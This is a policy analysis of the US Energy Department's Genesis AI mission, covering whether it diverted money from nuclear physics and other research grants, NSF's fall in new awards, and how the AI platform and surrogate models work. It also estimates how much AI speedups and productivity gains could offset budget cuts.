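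| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Running facilities | $56 million | $61 million |
| Construction | $20 million | $22 million |
| AI mission | None | $2.4 million |
| Grants in mid-term | $16 million | $16 million |
| Grants up for renewal | $8 million | $3.6 million |
| **Total** | **$100 million** | **$105 million** |

Money for renewals has fallen by 55 per cent, even though the budget has grown by 5 per cent. Genesis takes only about 2 per cent of the budget but caused more than half of that fall. Without it, renewal money would still have fallen by a quarter, so a professor whose grant expired that year couldn't tell whether Genesis was the reason it wasn't renewed.

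*DOE Office of High Energy & Nuclear Physics Report* (Stephenson, 2026), by the programme's director of physics research, lists the actual 2026 figures for nuclear physics as $481 million for facilities, $210 million for research and $175 million for construction and equipment. The programme's largest project, the Electron-Ion Collider, will cost an estimated $1.7 billion to $2.8 billion and take until about the end of 2035. Brookhaven's old collider stopped in February, but DOE still pays for scientists to analyse its data and keeps part of the machine running for other uses.

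Research would also absorb most of any cut in 2027. Stephenson (2026), in *DOE Office of Nuclear Physics Report*, told physicists in June that the president's request would cut nuclear physics research by $62.1 million. That is about 30 per cent of the research budget and more than four-fifths of the programme's net loss. As in the invented example, the House bill would raise the programme's total, to $871 million, but still leave research about $10 million lower.

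### The nuclear physicists' letter

The best evidence that Genesis displaced other research is *Support for research in nuclear physics*, a letter from the American Physical Society's Division of Nuclear Physics to the congressional subcommittee that handles DOE's budget. The division's leaders posted the letter as a petition on 31 March 2026, and 843 people signed it. The leaders wrote that researchers had recently learned that they should expect most nuclear physics research budgets to be cut by a third, in a year when the whole programme grew by 5 per cent. They expected the cuts to defund more than a third of university research groups.

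The physicists suspected two causes of the cut. Congress had asked DOE "to give priority to optimizing operations at NP facilities", and they thought DOE had interpreted this in a way that left too little for research. The other suspected cause was Genesis, which had no appropriation of its own. They wrote that they welcomed AI and wanted the facilities to run, but that the machines "cannot run without us, the nuclear physicists". They didn't estimate how much of the cut came from each cause.

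The letter describes what researchers expected in March, before DOE had chosen any winners in the Genesis competition, and the people who wrote it were asking for money for their own field. But they had reason to be careful, because they sent it to legislators who could easily check its claims with DOE.

A cut of a third is hard to reconcile with DOE's total for nuclear physics research. If that total had fallen by a third to $210 million, it would have been about $315 million in 2025, or 38 per cent of the $825.6 million that DOE's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief* gives for the programme that year, compared with 24 per cent in 2026. The physicists were more likely describing ordinary grants. If about a third of those grants expired in 2026 and DOE renewed none of them, spending on such grants would fall by a third and about a third of the groups would lose their funding, which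 fits both predictions in the letter.

If ordinary grants fell by more than the research total did, something else in the total must have grown, and Genesis is an obvious candidate. The budget charts in Rameika's *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)* (2026) include money from the July 2025 tax and spending law, which Congress used to pay for AI models and the American Science Cloud. Rameika noted that in particle physics, that law's money went only to research. Genesis may therefore have brought some new money into physics while ordinary grants shrank, and the research total would not show these changes separately.

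### The claim that a tenth of the budget moved

Two April posts on the blog of Granted AI, a company that sells software for writing grant applications, went further and put the amount redirected to Genesis at close to a tenth. Neither post gives a source for the figure, and they disagree about how much money would be left for renewals in nuclear physics. Klein (2026), in *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, wrote that it would fall short by a third. Four days later, Almeida (2026), in *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI*, wrote that there would be none left.

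Klein and Almeida both started from an 18 per cent cut in nuclear physics research, which Almeida said had reduced it to $196 million. That figure is plausible, because DOE told physicists in March that research made up 23 per cent of the programme, or about $199 million. Almeida's figures imply that research had $239 million in 2025, and that a third of it, about $80 million, would have been due for renewal. The 18 per cent cut removes $43 million. Moving a tenth of the remainder to Genesis removes another $20 million, leaving $17 million for renewals, about a fifth of what the expiring grants had cost. Klein's shortfall of a third is much too small given his own assumptions, and Almeida's figure of zero is nearly right if those assumptions are correct.

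The claim also changes a great deal depending on whether the tenth is of research funding or of the whole programme. For nuclear physics, a tenth of research funding is about $21 million, while a tenth of the whole programme is $87 million, more than all the grants likely to expire in a year.

A tenth of the Office of Science's whole budget would be $840 million. DOE's first Genesis investments and its March competition together came to about $614 million, of which up to $150 million came from the July 2025 law. The rest equals 5.5 per cent of the office's 2026 budget, but part of it came from DOE's energy offices and earlier years' appropriations. The office would have needed to spend several hundred million dollars more on Genesis to reach a tenth of its budget, so a tenth of its research grants is much more plausible.

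Some Genesis work takes place inside the ordinary programmes. In March, Rameika and Mantica (2026) told DOE's science advisers in *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP) 101* that particle physicists were preparing datasets for the mission and building AI tools through small "seedling" teams. Their slides on Genesis give no cost for this work. Stephenson's presentations in May and June also describe the role of nuclear physics in the mission without giving an amount.

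### How Gil's denial compares with the records

Gil rejected the reports of diversion in his interview with Zhang, published on 20 November 2026. He has a reasonable case if diversion means taking money away from research. Genesis awards pay for research, universities lead most of the projects, and some of the money has gone back to the fields the complaints came from. A list from Berkeley Lab includes competition topics that the nuclear and particle physics offices sponsored, such as using quantum computers to study atomic nuclei. Duke physicists Steffen Bass and Kate Scholberg lead Phase I projects in nuclear physics and astrophysics, according to the university's *Trinity Teams Receive DOE Genesis Mission Awards*.

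But the physicists complained that money was moving from one kind of research to another, and the records contradict him on that. DOE paid for the March competition with existing funds. Some of that money may not have been about to go to any other project, but the part from 2026 could have paid for other grants. A Genesis award also doesn't replace an ordinary one, because nine months of Phase I money can't support a doctoral student through a degree.

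DOE also plans to give AI higher priority for the Office of Science's resources. According to Rameika's slides in May, the office's advisory committee must identify "how to prioritize [Office of Science] resources to accelerate the application of AI". The committee must also draw up a ten-year plan for achieving the Genesis Mission. This doesn't prove that DOE had already moved money, but when the budget barely grows, giving priority to AI leaves less for other work.

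Gil told Wilkinson in November that he had spent months asking Congress for more money. Until Congress provides it, Genesis can expand only by using money that DOE could have spent on something else. DOE could answer much of the criticism by publishing what each programme contributed to the mission and how many expiring grants it declined to renew.

### The merger of particle and nuclear physics

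In March, while the nuclear physicists were worrying about their grants, DOE also combined its offices of nuclear physics and high energy physics, which studies elementary particles (McKenzie, 2026, *DOE Reorganizes Office of Science*). The two had been separate offices since the early 2000s and had submitted separate budget requests since the late 1970s. DOE said the wider reorganisation would leave the Office of Science "best positioned to meet its goals" but publicly gave few details. McKenzie wrote that the two offices' distinct missions and cultures might be hard to combine.

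Nuclear physics is the smaller field in the merger, and its supporters have reason to fear that the priorities of particle physics will prevail. By May, Regina Rameika, who had run the particle physics office, was in charge of the merged office and was also acting head of nuclear physics. She told a joint meeting of the two communities that their overlapping interests would make the transition smooth.

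So far, the merger has not combined the budgets. The 2027 request and the House bill give each field its own amount, and Stephenson was still presenting nuclear physics separately in June. The merger therefore can't explain the loss of grants in 2026, although a single manager may find it easier to propose trade-offs between the fields in later years.

Physicists had already lost some influence over such decisions. In September 2025, DOE announced that one committee would replace the six that advised the Office of Science, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The six included a particle physics panel dating from 1967, which oversaw the field's ten-year plans, and a nuclear science committee dating from 1977, which DOE shared with NSF. Specialists on each committee could object publicly when DOE departed from a plan they had helped write. The new committee covers all the sciences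 DOE funds, and Rameika and Mantica gave it a "101" on their fields in March.

Observers feared that AI would crowd out other science even before the nuclear physics cuts. When DOE created separate offices for fusion and for AI and quantum technology in November 2025, Cho reported in Science magazine that observers thought the Office of Science could shrink into an "office of misfit research". A former senior manager there told him the new offices might be a "performative" gesture to please the White House, but thought the Office of Science really was being marginalised. Congress has since kept the office's total budget up, so the fear has not come true in the way Cho's sources described.

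### The open call for basic research

DOE still runs a large competition for research outside its chosen priorities. Each autumn, the Office of Science issues an "open call" for proposals in any of its fields that its more specific competitions don't cover. The call offers up to $400 million for fiscal 2027, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Up to $400 Million for Basic Research* (2026), and covers all the main programmes, including nuclear physics.

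The call is over a third larger than the Genesis competition, so DOE has not stopped funding basic research. But the announcement includes no figures for earlier years, so it doesn't show whether the call is growing or shrinking. DOE also announced the call before Congress had passed a full budget for 2027. The $400 million is a maximum, and if money runs short, the office can make fewer awards without changing the announced figure.

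The open call matters most to researchers who have few other places to apply. In May, Stephenson listed four DOE funding opportunities for nuclear physicists in fiscal 2026: the open call, Genesis, one for early-career scientists, and one for partnerships between national laboratories and states that receive little federal research money. An established professor in a state such as California who has no use for AI could probably apply only to the open call.

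### NSF's new grants at a 40-year low

NSF publishes its awards, so outside groups can count them. By mid-April 2026, over halfway through the fiscal year, NSF had made 613 awards, according to figures in APS News from Grant Witness, a nonprofit that tracks federal research funding. That was about a fifth of the number at the same point in fiscal 2021 to 2024, and the awards were worth about a third of the usual amount. NIH was also behind, with about 10,000 awards compared with the usual 18,000.

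NSF then began making awards faster. It had made 5,684 new awards by 19 August and was on course for about 6,100 by the end of the fiscal year, according to Wen (2026), *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* ("NSF's new awards fall to a 40-year low"), a Chinese summary of a report in Nature. NSF last made so few new awards in the early 1980s.

| Fiscal year | New NSF awards | Change from 2021–24 average |
|---|---|---|
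| 2021–24 average | About 11,300 | |
| 2025 | About 8,700 | −23% |
| 2026 (August estimate) | About 6,100 | −46% |

Wen's account gives only the 2026 number directly. The other two are calculated from its percentages, which put 2026 about 30 per cent below 2025. These numbers appear to cover more types of award than the 5,800 research grants that NSF's budget request lists for 2025.

In April, NSF's awards were four-fifths below the usual level, but the shortfall shrank to a little under half as the agency caught up. NSF was still on course to make about 5,200 fewer awards than usual in 2026. Congress had kept its budget almost level, so a cut by Congress can't explain the drop.

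According to Wen, the main cause in 2026 was that NSF put $1 billion of its $8.8 billion budget into a central account that its core grant programmes could not use. An NSF employee who asked not to be named said most of the money was for a programme of grand research challenges in fields such as advanced materials and AI. Neal Lane, who directed NSF under President Clinton, said holding back so much of the agency's budget in one year was unprecedented. NSF's spokesperson did not directly answer questions about the money.

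If the employee is right, NSF moved several times as much money towards priorities that include AI as DOE offered in its Genesis competition. This would be the largest known example of the trade-off that critics feared. But the claim depends on one anonymous source, and the programme covers fields other than AI. It is also unclear whether NSF counts the programme towards Genesis, although, according to Kovac, Kratsios said in July that NSF would provide part of the $5 billion in federal commitments.

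Members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. According to Kovac, Kratsios said he wasn't aware of the details and that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. In late September, with the fiscal year about to end, NSF was still more than $1 billion behind on its grants, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). The two figures may well refer to the same money.

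### Why paying in advance reduces new grants

Another cause, unrelated to AI, is a change in how NSF pays for grants. It used to pay for many of them in yearly instalments. According to Wen, NSF staff say they can now rarely do so and must pay for new grants in full at the start. NSF has also been paying off the remaining instalments on older grants.

Suppose an agency has $90 million a year for three-year grants that cost $300,000 a year each. Paying in instalments, it can start 100 grants every year and support 300 at a time. If it switches to paying in full, each new grant costs $900,000 up front. In the first year, the 200 older grants still need $60 million, and the remaining $30 million pays for only 33 new ones. The agency can start 67 in the second year. By the third, the older grants are paid off and it can start 100 again.

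The agency spends the same amount, but it makes a whole year's worth fewer new grants during the change. Paying off the older grants early makes the first-year drop larger but the recovery faster. Part of the fall in NSF awards may be temporary. If so, the number of awards should recover in 2027 and 2028. The change also helps explain why the value of NSF's awards in April had fallen less than their number.

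NSF's spokesperson said the agency was concentrating on larger and longer grants, but that doesn't explain why it still had a billion dollars unawarded in late September. Concentrating on larger grants is a legitimate choice, since a small grant can take a lot of a researcher's time for little money.

### Which fields lost most

The fall was uneven. The White House wants to close NSF's social science directorate. Congress had not agreed to this, but by August the directorate had made only 84 new awards, about 11 per cent of its usual number. Most were in subjects such as AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, while sociology, economics, political science, archaeology and geography received none, according to Wen.

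*Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reported in September that awards fell sharply in astronomy and materials science and less in physics. The drop in materials science is odd because the administration lists advanced materials among its priorities. One possible reason is that money for the subject was still in the central account.

In August, NSF announced 12 new funding opportunities for foundational research, worth more than $1.5 billion in total. This money came too late to raise the 2026 totals much, but it could increase the number of awards in 2027. Congress normally gives NSF two years to commit its research money, so the agency may also be able to use some of what it held back.

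NSF will have to do this without settled leadership. AIP's *Science Policy This Week* (2026) reports that the agency's acting head leaves at the end of 2026 and that the Senate committee considering Jim O'Neill, Trump's nominee for director, cancelled its vote in November. The next Senate, which Democrats will control, will probably have to decide on the nomination.

APS News reported that NSF and NIH also cancelled thousands of existing grants in fiscal 2025. A cancellation can do more damage than a rejected proposal because the laboratory has already hired people and started work. The cancellations began before Trump created Genesis in November 2025, so the mission can't have caused them, even if it later benefited from some of the money they freed.

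### DOE's cancelled energy grants

DOE's best-documented cancellations also came before the mission. In September 2025, DOE recommended ending 624 Biden-era clean energy grants. OMB cut the list to 284, and DOE terminated those in October, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. OMB director Russell Vought put their value at nearly $8 billion. All but one involved a state that voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and had two senators who caucused with the Democrats.

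Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House hearing on 10 June 2026 that "no decisions were made on politics". Five weeks later, in a case that University of California researchers had brought over their own grants, senior DOE lawyer Jeff Novak conceded in writing that OMB's choices were "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state". DOE agreed to the statement to avoid handing over evidence. The other 340 grants on its list, all linked to a state that had voted for Trump or had a Republican senator, were kept.

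These grants were for energy projects and averaged about $28 million each, so most were very different from a professor's research grant. DOE's admission does not connect the savings to Genesis. The administration did ask to use unspent hydrogen funds for its AI office, but Congress has not agreed.

The case does show that OMB can overrule DOE on individual awards for reasons unrelated to their merit. A university considering a three-year Genesis project in California or Massachusetts has to account for that risk. The case is also a reason to be cautious about official denials, including Gil's. Wright may have believed what he told the House, since DOE's own list had included states of both kinds, but he was wrong about OMB's decisions.

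### What individual researchers report

The personal accounts are harder to use as evidence. Klein's post begins with a nuclear physicist whose DOE grant, which supports two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher, was about to expire with little hope of renewal. Her situation is plausible given the division's letter, but Klein doesn't name her or her university, and his company sells help with grant applications.

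Eric Yu, who does AI research at the University of North Carolina, told Tech Policy Press that a lack of funding had led his computer science department to limit recruitment to three graduate researchers, starting in 2024. Trump returned to office in January 2025, so his administration can't have caused the limit, although later cuts may have made it harder to lift.

Yu's other observation fits the NSF figures better. He said many professors had recruited no new researchers "last year" (2025), when NSF made about a quarter fewer new awards than usual. He said professors of Chinese background were especially vulnerable because they relied more on NSF, whose funding they saw as more neutral. This is his impression of his colleagues, and he gave no numbers. If he is right, some university AI researchers depend on the agency whose grants have fallen most clearly, and a DOE competition that requires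 outside partners may be a poor substitute for those grants.

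## What the AI platform does and what it has shown

Genesis uses money that DOE could have spent on other research, so the case for it depends partly on what that money buys. Its centrepiece is the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to let scientists use DOE's computers, data, AI models and robotic laboratories as one system. DOE opened it to the first research teams in July 2026. Officials have reported AI models that make predictions from 100 to more than a million times faster than older methods. But these speedups are for single steps in a research project, and the officials gave few details that would let outsiders check them.

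### The parts of the platform

The platform combines the supercomputers that DOE already uses for simulations with new ones for AI. According to POWER magazine's *The Genesis Mission* (Larson, 2026), two of the new machines, Lux and Equinox, will each have about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI calculations, and a third, Solstice, due in 2027, will have about 100,000. The new machines will train models on DOE's data and adapt commercial AI models to physics, chemistry and other sciences.

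The American Science Cloud links these machines to one another and to the laboratories' data. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a set of Department of Energy (DOE) slides from March, lists 17 partners that supply the cloud's infrastructure. They include the big computing centres, the high-speed network between laboratories, several data archives and a digital twin of a fusion experiment in San Diego. The cloud's software keeps catalogues of data and models, moves files, starts computing jobs and checks who may use what. Zhang reported that DOE's first Genesis awards included $40 million for the cloud.

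The data mostly stay where they are. Grisham (2026), who helps lead the mission's data team, told a DOE conference in May that each research field will register its data with the platform but remain responsible for curating them and controlling access. Every dataset needs at least a catalogue entry that software can search. A "data card" describes how the files fit together, and the most valuable datasets also get a human-written datasheet on how the data were produced and where they are unreliable. These notes matter because a model can't distinguish a real change in temperature from the effect of a new thermometer unless somebody recorded the replacement.

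The platform will give scientists access to several kinds of AI model. Commercial language models can read papers, write code and plan work, while the Department of Energy's own models learn from measurements and simulations in particular fields. AI agents use these models to carry out tasks. In its fact sheet *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, the department promises enough capacity to keep hundreds of agents working on long scientific tasks at once.

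Automated laboratories are the least developed part of the shared system. In October, DOE announced $30 million over three years for four places to test robotics and automated science, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). But robots already work around the clock on battery chemistry and cancer therapies, as Sisson (2026) describes in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

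### One turn of the research loop

The platform's parts are meant to work together in a loop. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL, 2026) show separate agents for gathering knowledge, forming hypotheses, setting up simulations, designing experiments and running a robotic laboratory. A team might use them to look for a molecule that binds terbium, a rare earth metal, but not the very similar metals found next to it in ore.

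One agent searches papers and databases for molecules that bind metals. Another uses the results to propose 10,000 candidates. A fast AI model predicts how strongly each would bind terbium, and the team keeps the best 50. An agent then prepares detailed simulations of those 50, which take much longer but are more reliable. Ten still look good, so the robotic laboratory makes them and measures how well they work, and perhaps two succeed.

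The team adds all ten measurements, including the eight failures, to the training data and retrains the fast model, which improves its next predictions. This corrects a problem that any large search creates. If a model makes random errors, its top 50 of 10,000 candidates will include many that it overrated, because overrating moves a candidate up the ranking. Without simulations and experiments to catch these errors, a faster search would mainly produce overrated candidates more quickly.

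Scientists used such loops before Genesis. In LLNL's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific discovery*, Rob Neely, who runs weapons simulation at Livermore, traces the approach to the laboratory's work on COVID-19 antibodies. Genesis would give many more teams the equipment to run them. In GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026), Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, promised "closed, self-reinforcing loops" on the platform.

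People will still have to approve some steps. The LLNL slides include recommendations from a Genesis working meeting to give agents more freedom only as they prove reliable. An agent searching the literature would need little more than a spending limit and a log of its actions. One running a long series of simulations would need a person to review its plan and approve expensive steps. Agents that control physical equipment would have to follow fixed procedures, with independent sensors and an emergency stop. These precautions are sensible, but they mean the loop will often wait for a person at its most expensive points.

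### How a surrogate model works

The fast model in the loop is often a surrogate, an AI model that imitates a slower simulation. Gil's usual example is fusion. Physicists have computer codes that closely match real experiments, but a single run can take days, weeks or months. To build a surrogate, a team runs the code many times with different settings and trains a neural network on the results. The network can then estimate the outcome for new settings without working through the physics moment by moment. Gil told POWER magazine that such models make predictions thousands to tens of thousands of times faster.

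That figure is believable for one prediction. *Extending Grid Foundation Models for Phasor-Domain Dynamic Simulation* (2026) reports a comparable test on power grids. A conventional program took three to five seconds to simulate ten seconds of a grid's behaviour, and the AI model took three to five milliseconds, making it 924 to 1,232 times faster, depending on the grid.

But the conventional program ran on one processor core, and most computers have many. When the researchers assumed that the conventional program made perfect use of 24 cores and let the AI model handle many cases at once, the AI model was 67 to 4,155 times faster. A reported speed-up therefore means little unless readers know what hardware each program used. Neither comparison includes the AI model's training time.

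A surrogate also copies any errors in the simulation it learned from, and it can fail on cases unlike its training data. Developers can reduce this risk by building physics into the training. The software described in *gridfm-datakit-v1* (2025) hides some of a power grid's values, has a neural network fill them in, and penalises answers that break the power-balance equations.

Grid foundation models remain hard to test on new cases. *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (2026) reports no known earlier test of such a model on a grid with added components. The programs that generate training data typically remove lines and equipment to imitate failures, but planners who want to connect new power stations need examples with equipment added.

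### From 10,000 times faster to 1.4 times faster

Suppose a fusion team wants to compare 10,000 reactor designs, and one simulation takes ten hours. Simulating them all would take 100,000 hours of computer time. A surrogate model that is 10,000 times faster needs 3.6 seconds per design, but the team has to build it first and check its best answers afterwards.

| Step | Computer time |
|---|---|
| 1,000 simulations to produce training data | 10,000 hours |
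| Training the surrogate | 200 hours |
| 10,000 predictions at 3.6 seconds each | 10 hours |
| Full simulations of the best 50 designs | 500 hours |
| **Total** | **10,710 hours** |

The team uses almost 90 per cent less computer time, so this stage of the work is about nine times faster. The training simulations take up nearly all the remaining time.

The gain for the whole project is smaller still. With a dozen computers, the original simulations would have taken nearly a year, and the surrogate cuts that to about five weeks. But the team also needs two years to plan the work, build parts and test them. Its three-year project now takes a little over two years, about 1.4 times faster. Even if the computing took no time, the project would be only 1.5 times faster.

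Surrogates have two advantages that this calculation leaves out. Another team could reuse the model and skip the training, which would cut its computing to 510 hours. The first team could also search far more widely. Predictions for a million designs would take 1,000 hours, while full simulations of them would take its dozen computers 95 years. A wider search might find a much better reactor, or save the team a year by helping it avoid a failed prototype.

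When Gil testified to Congress in December 2025, he did not distinguish between speeding up one step of a project and speeding up the whole project. He cited accelerations of "100x, 1,000x, 10,000x" and warned that a rival who adopted AI first would be "1,000x better", according to Zhang. His colleague Grisham gave a more modest goal of results 10 to 100 times faster in priority fields, and the mission's official target is only to double research productivity in ten years. These numbers can all be right, because the gain shrinks as the comparison includes more of the work. Faster calculations alone will rarely halve the time a project takes, which is what doubling its speed requires. The robotic laboratories could matter more, since they would shorten the experiments.

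### What DOE has demonstrated

Most of the results that DOE has described come from individual laboratories, and several began before the shared platform opened.

| Task | Comparison | Reported result | Paper cited with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how fusion designs behave | Simulations that take days to months | Thousands to tens of thousands of times faster | None |
| Calculating power flows in a grid | Conventional calculation | 100 times faster | None |
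| Predicting the behaviour of SLAC's accelerator | None | More than a million times faster | None |
| Finding molecules that capture terbium | Current process of more than 500 chemical steps | Two molecules, and potentially fewer than five steps | None |
| Learning from particle collisions | Expected gains from more data and larger models | Results matched the expected pattern | None |
| Correcting applications to connect to the grid | Current application process | Studies could start up to a year sooner | None |

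The uncited results may still be true, and some of these teams may have published their methods elsewhere. But newsletters and interviews rarely include the error rates, hardware and training costs readers need to judge such claims. DOE requires more of its own Phase I teams, which must measure what AI adds.

Power grids are one of the strongest cases. Brookhaven is building a model called Grid FM, and Gil told POWER magazine that it could help planners in Texas examine more than 1,000 places to connect new equipment, 4,000 possible failures and ten daily patterns of demand in five-minute intervals. Covering every combination would take about 11.5 billion calculations, close to Gil's figure of 10 billion. He said that conventional methods would take 20 years and that the team expected to finish in two months.

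A surrogate suits this task because training it takes little computation compared with the huge number of calculations required. According to *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, another grid model needed 15,000 solved cases, a tiny fraction of 10 billion, to adapt to a network about as large as the Texas one. The two-month figure is still a forecast, and Gil didn't say how many computers the 20-year figure is based on. Conventional power-flow calculations can run in parallel, so a planner with 100 times as many processors could also finish in a few months, at a much higher cost.

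The largest number comes from SLAC, the accelerator laboratory in California. In his August newsletter for the Department of Energy, Gil wrote that SLAC researchers had made a digital twin's predictions "over a million-fold" faster. He said only that adjusting the beam for each user was now "much faster". A figure for that would be more useful, because operators and outside scientists care mainly about the beam. Gil also reported a world record for X-ray pulses per second, but he did not credit AI with it.

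Brookhaven's terbium work is closer to a discovery than a faster calculation is, because it produced a new physical result. AI helped the lab's scientists find two biological molecules that capture the metal, which they hope will help replace a long and toxic industrial process. Two molecules are far from a working process, and Gil didn't say how many the team would have found without AI.

The Genesis summit on 22 July added little evidence of this kind. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Summit Agenda* (2026) lists four three-minute talks in the opening session, on mathematics, imaging, the grid and national security. That is enough time to show what a model does, but hardly enough to explain how well it was tested. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit* reports that Hendrik Hamann, the laboratory's chief AI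 scientist, gave the talk on the grid.

Gil told POWER magazine that success would mean 50 to 100 breakthroughs comparable to AlphaFold within three to five years. None of the results above is on that scale, though most of the mission's research teams were chosen only in July.

### Whether DOE met the August deadline

The order in the Federal Register gave DOE until 21 August 2026 to try to demonstrate a first version of the platform on at least one national challenge. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026), Gil had promised a "minimum viable product", a basic but usable version, during the year. DOE presented the platform at the July summit, 30 days before the deadline.

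The presentation was a recorded video, shown after several delays and false starts. Some attendees were disappointed that it wasn't live, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The video showed a gateway where researchers choose an AI model, create an access key and start work without buying the service themselves. Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, said the team had focused on giving every partner a single login. That took months of administrative and technical work because each institution has its own rules for admitting users. DOE then offered access to the 342 organisations in the first research teams.

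DOE almost certainly did what the order required, since it only had to try. It is less clear whether the platform was working for one of the challenges by August. A login and a choice of models are useful, but the order called for a capability that a team could apply to a problem such as fusion or critical minerals. The strongest proof would be a published result from a team that had used the platform to complete a task in one of these fields.

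DOE does not appear to have announced that it met the deadline. Gil wrote about the summit and the mission's new projects in his newsletter at the end of August but didn't mention the milestone. In September, DOE still said on its main page for the mission that it "is building" the platform. Johney Green, the director of Savannah River National Laboratory, told FedScoop in July that he looked forward to using it "as it emerges". A first version can work while engineers are still building the rest, so these statements don't show that DOE missed the deadline.

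DOE's first yearly report on the mission, due on 24 November, could settle the question, but the order doesn't require DOE to publish it.

### What the platform needs from other budgets

DOE could build the first version largely from computers, data and laboratories it already had. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) expected this in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* and warned that the full plan would depend on Congress. The full plan also depends on budgets that aren't labeled as Genesis funding.

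Data are the clearest example. Each research field maintains its own data, so a cut to that field can damage the platform's data even while spending on the platform grows. Grisham said the remaining work includes modernising large collections of old records, agreeing on who may use them and training staff. Security is also difficult, because an agent might combine harmless datasets into something sensitive. A DOE presentation from the same conference, which LLNL published, called data management "much more complex than generally understood".

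The proposal to end most data management in DOE's environmental research, which Congress has not accepted, shows how this could happen. The Genesis competition includes a challenge on predicting the water available for energy production, and the LLNL slides list the biological and environmental research division as its sponsor. A model of river flows needs records that are consistent over decades. When an agency moves a river gauge or replaces a sensor, someone has to correct the records and explain the correction. If DOE dismissed the people who do this, it would still have the old files, but newer data might not match them, and fewer people would know why.

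Grisham expects AI to take over some of this work by producing catalogue entries and data cards, and perhaps first drafts of the datasheets. She still wants people to write the final datasheets, because these record knowledge that scientists have not written down before.

The platform also needs new measurements. Brookhaven trained its particle physics model on 300 petabytes of data from a collider it has now shut down, according to *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026). Researchers can still train the model on the archived data, but they can't run new experiments at the collider. Seven laboratories are helping to connect their large research facilities to the American Science Cloud. The proposed cuts to research grants would leave fewer scientists to use these facilities.

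Many of those scientists work at universities. Gil wrote in the Department of Energy's *Genesis University Summit Breakout Summaries Report* (2026) that the mission "depends fundamentally" on the wider scientific community, including academia. Access to the platform doesn't pay these scientists' salaries, and neither do the computing credits from companies.

Researchers also need some security before they will change how they work. Alex Jentsch, a physicist at Brookhaven, told Zhang that scientists keep to familiar methods partly because trying a new approach can be a career risk. He said Genesis had helped his colleagues explore less obvious uses of AI. A physicist whose grant is about to expire may be less willing to risk a new approach.

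## Whether AI gains could make up for smaller budgets

Gil defended the proposed science cuts in April by arguing that AI was making research more efficient. Doubling research productivity in ten years would take gains of about 7 per cent a year. At that pace, AI could make up for the requested cut to the Office of Science in about two years, but it couldn't make up for the requested cut to NSF within the mission's ten years. Both estimates assume that the gains reach the fields that lose money. Most studies of scientists who use AI find that they publish more, but few can show that AI is the cause.

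### What the target would measure

Neither the Department of Energy (DOE) nor the White House appears to have published a way to measure the target, and officials word it differently. On its *Genesis Mission* website, DOE promises to double "the productivity and impact of American research and innovation". In its report on the university summit, DOE mentions only "research and development productivity" but adds that critical discoveries will take months instead of years. That would be far more than a doubling, since cutting two years to two months, for example, is a twelvefold gain. NIH has a parallel goal in its *Bio Genesis Mission*, to double the pace of biomedical innovation within five to ten years.

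In June, Gil applied the target to the country's whole "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", Nextgov reported. Companies spend around $700 billion of that, according to *Science*, Kratsios's July report to the president (Kratsios, 2026). If company research became 2.4 times as productive, national research output would double without any improvement at universities or government laboratories.

Productivity is output divided by an input such as money or labour, so the choice of input matters too. Output per dollar can rise simply because funding falls. If NSF lost 55 per cent of its budget and the research it funds fell by only a tenth, output per dollar would double without any help from AI. Something like this could happen for a while, because scientists keep publishing results from old grants after new funding is cut. The target also mentions "impact", which presumably rules out success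 of this kind, but DOE hasn't said how it would measure impact either.

How productivity would change without AI is also unclear. CSIS reported that spending and researcher numbers have been rising faster than breakthroughs. If, for example, output per dollar would fall by 2 per cent a year without AI, then AI would have to add more than 9 per cent a year, rather than 7, for productivity to double.

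The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants DOE to choose fewer than its original 26 challenges and set numerical targets for them. The institute's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* cites the nuclear challenge, which aims to halve reactor schedules and operating costs, as a good example. Goals like these would be much easier to check than a doubling of all American research, though they would provide little information about research outside the chosen challenges.

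### How long AI would take to offset a cut

To double in ten years, productivity has to grow 7.2% a year. If an agency loses a share *c* of its budget, its output returns to the old level after *t* years, where 1.072^*t* × (1 − *c*) = 1.

| Proposed cut | Productivity gain needed | Years at the target pace |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science, 13% (president) | 1.15-fold | 2 |
| NSF, 20% (House committee) | 1.25-fold | 3 |
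| DOE chemistry research, 40% (president) | 1.7-fold | 7 |
| NSF, 55% (president) | 2.2-fold | 11 |
| DOE Earth and environmental research, 79% (president) | 4.8-fold | 23 |

Offsetting the cut requested for NSF would take a larger gain than the mission's ten-year target. Even if the mission met that target, NSF-funded research would still be about 10 per cent below its present level by then. With its present budget and the same gain, the agency would be funding twice as much research as it does now.

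Even if AI gains made up for a budget cut, researchers would produce less than they would have without the cut. AI would presumably improve whether or not Congress reduced the budget, so a 13 per cent cut would reduce output by 13 per cent in every year it lasted. Two years of AI progress would only return output to its level before the cut.

The calculation assumes that output falls in proportion to funding. Output might fall less if an agency stopped only its weakest projects, or more if the agency closed a facility that many projects relied on. The calculation also assumes that the gains begin at once and that budgets keep up with prices. With inflation at 2.5 per cent, a budget frozen for ten years would lose more than a fifth of its purchasing power.

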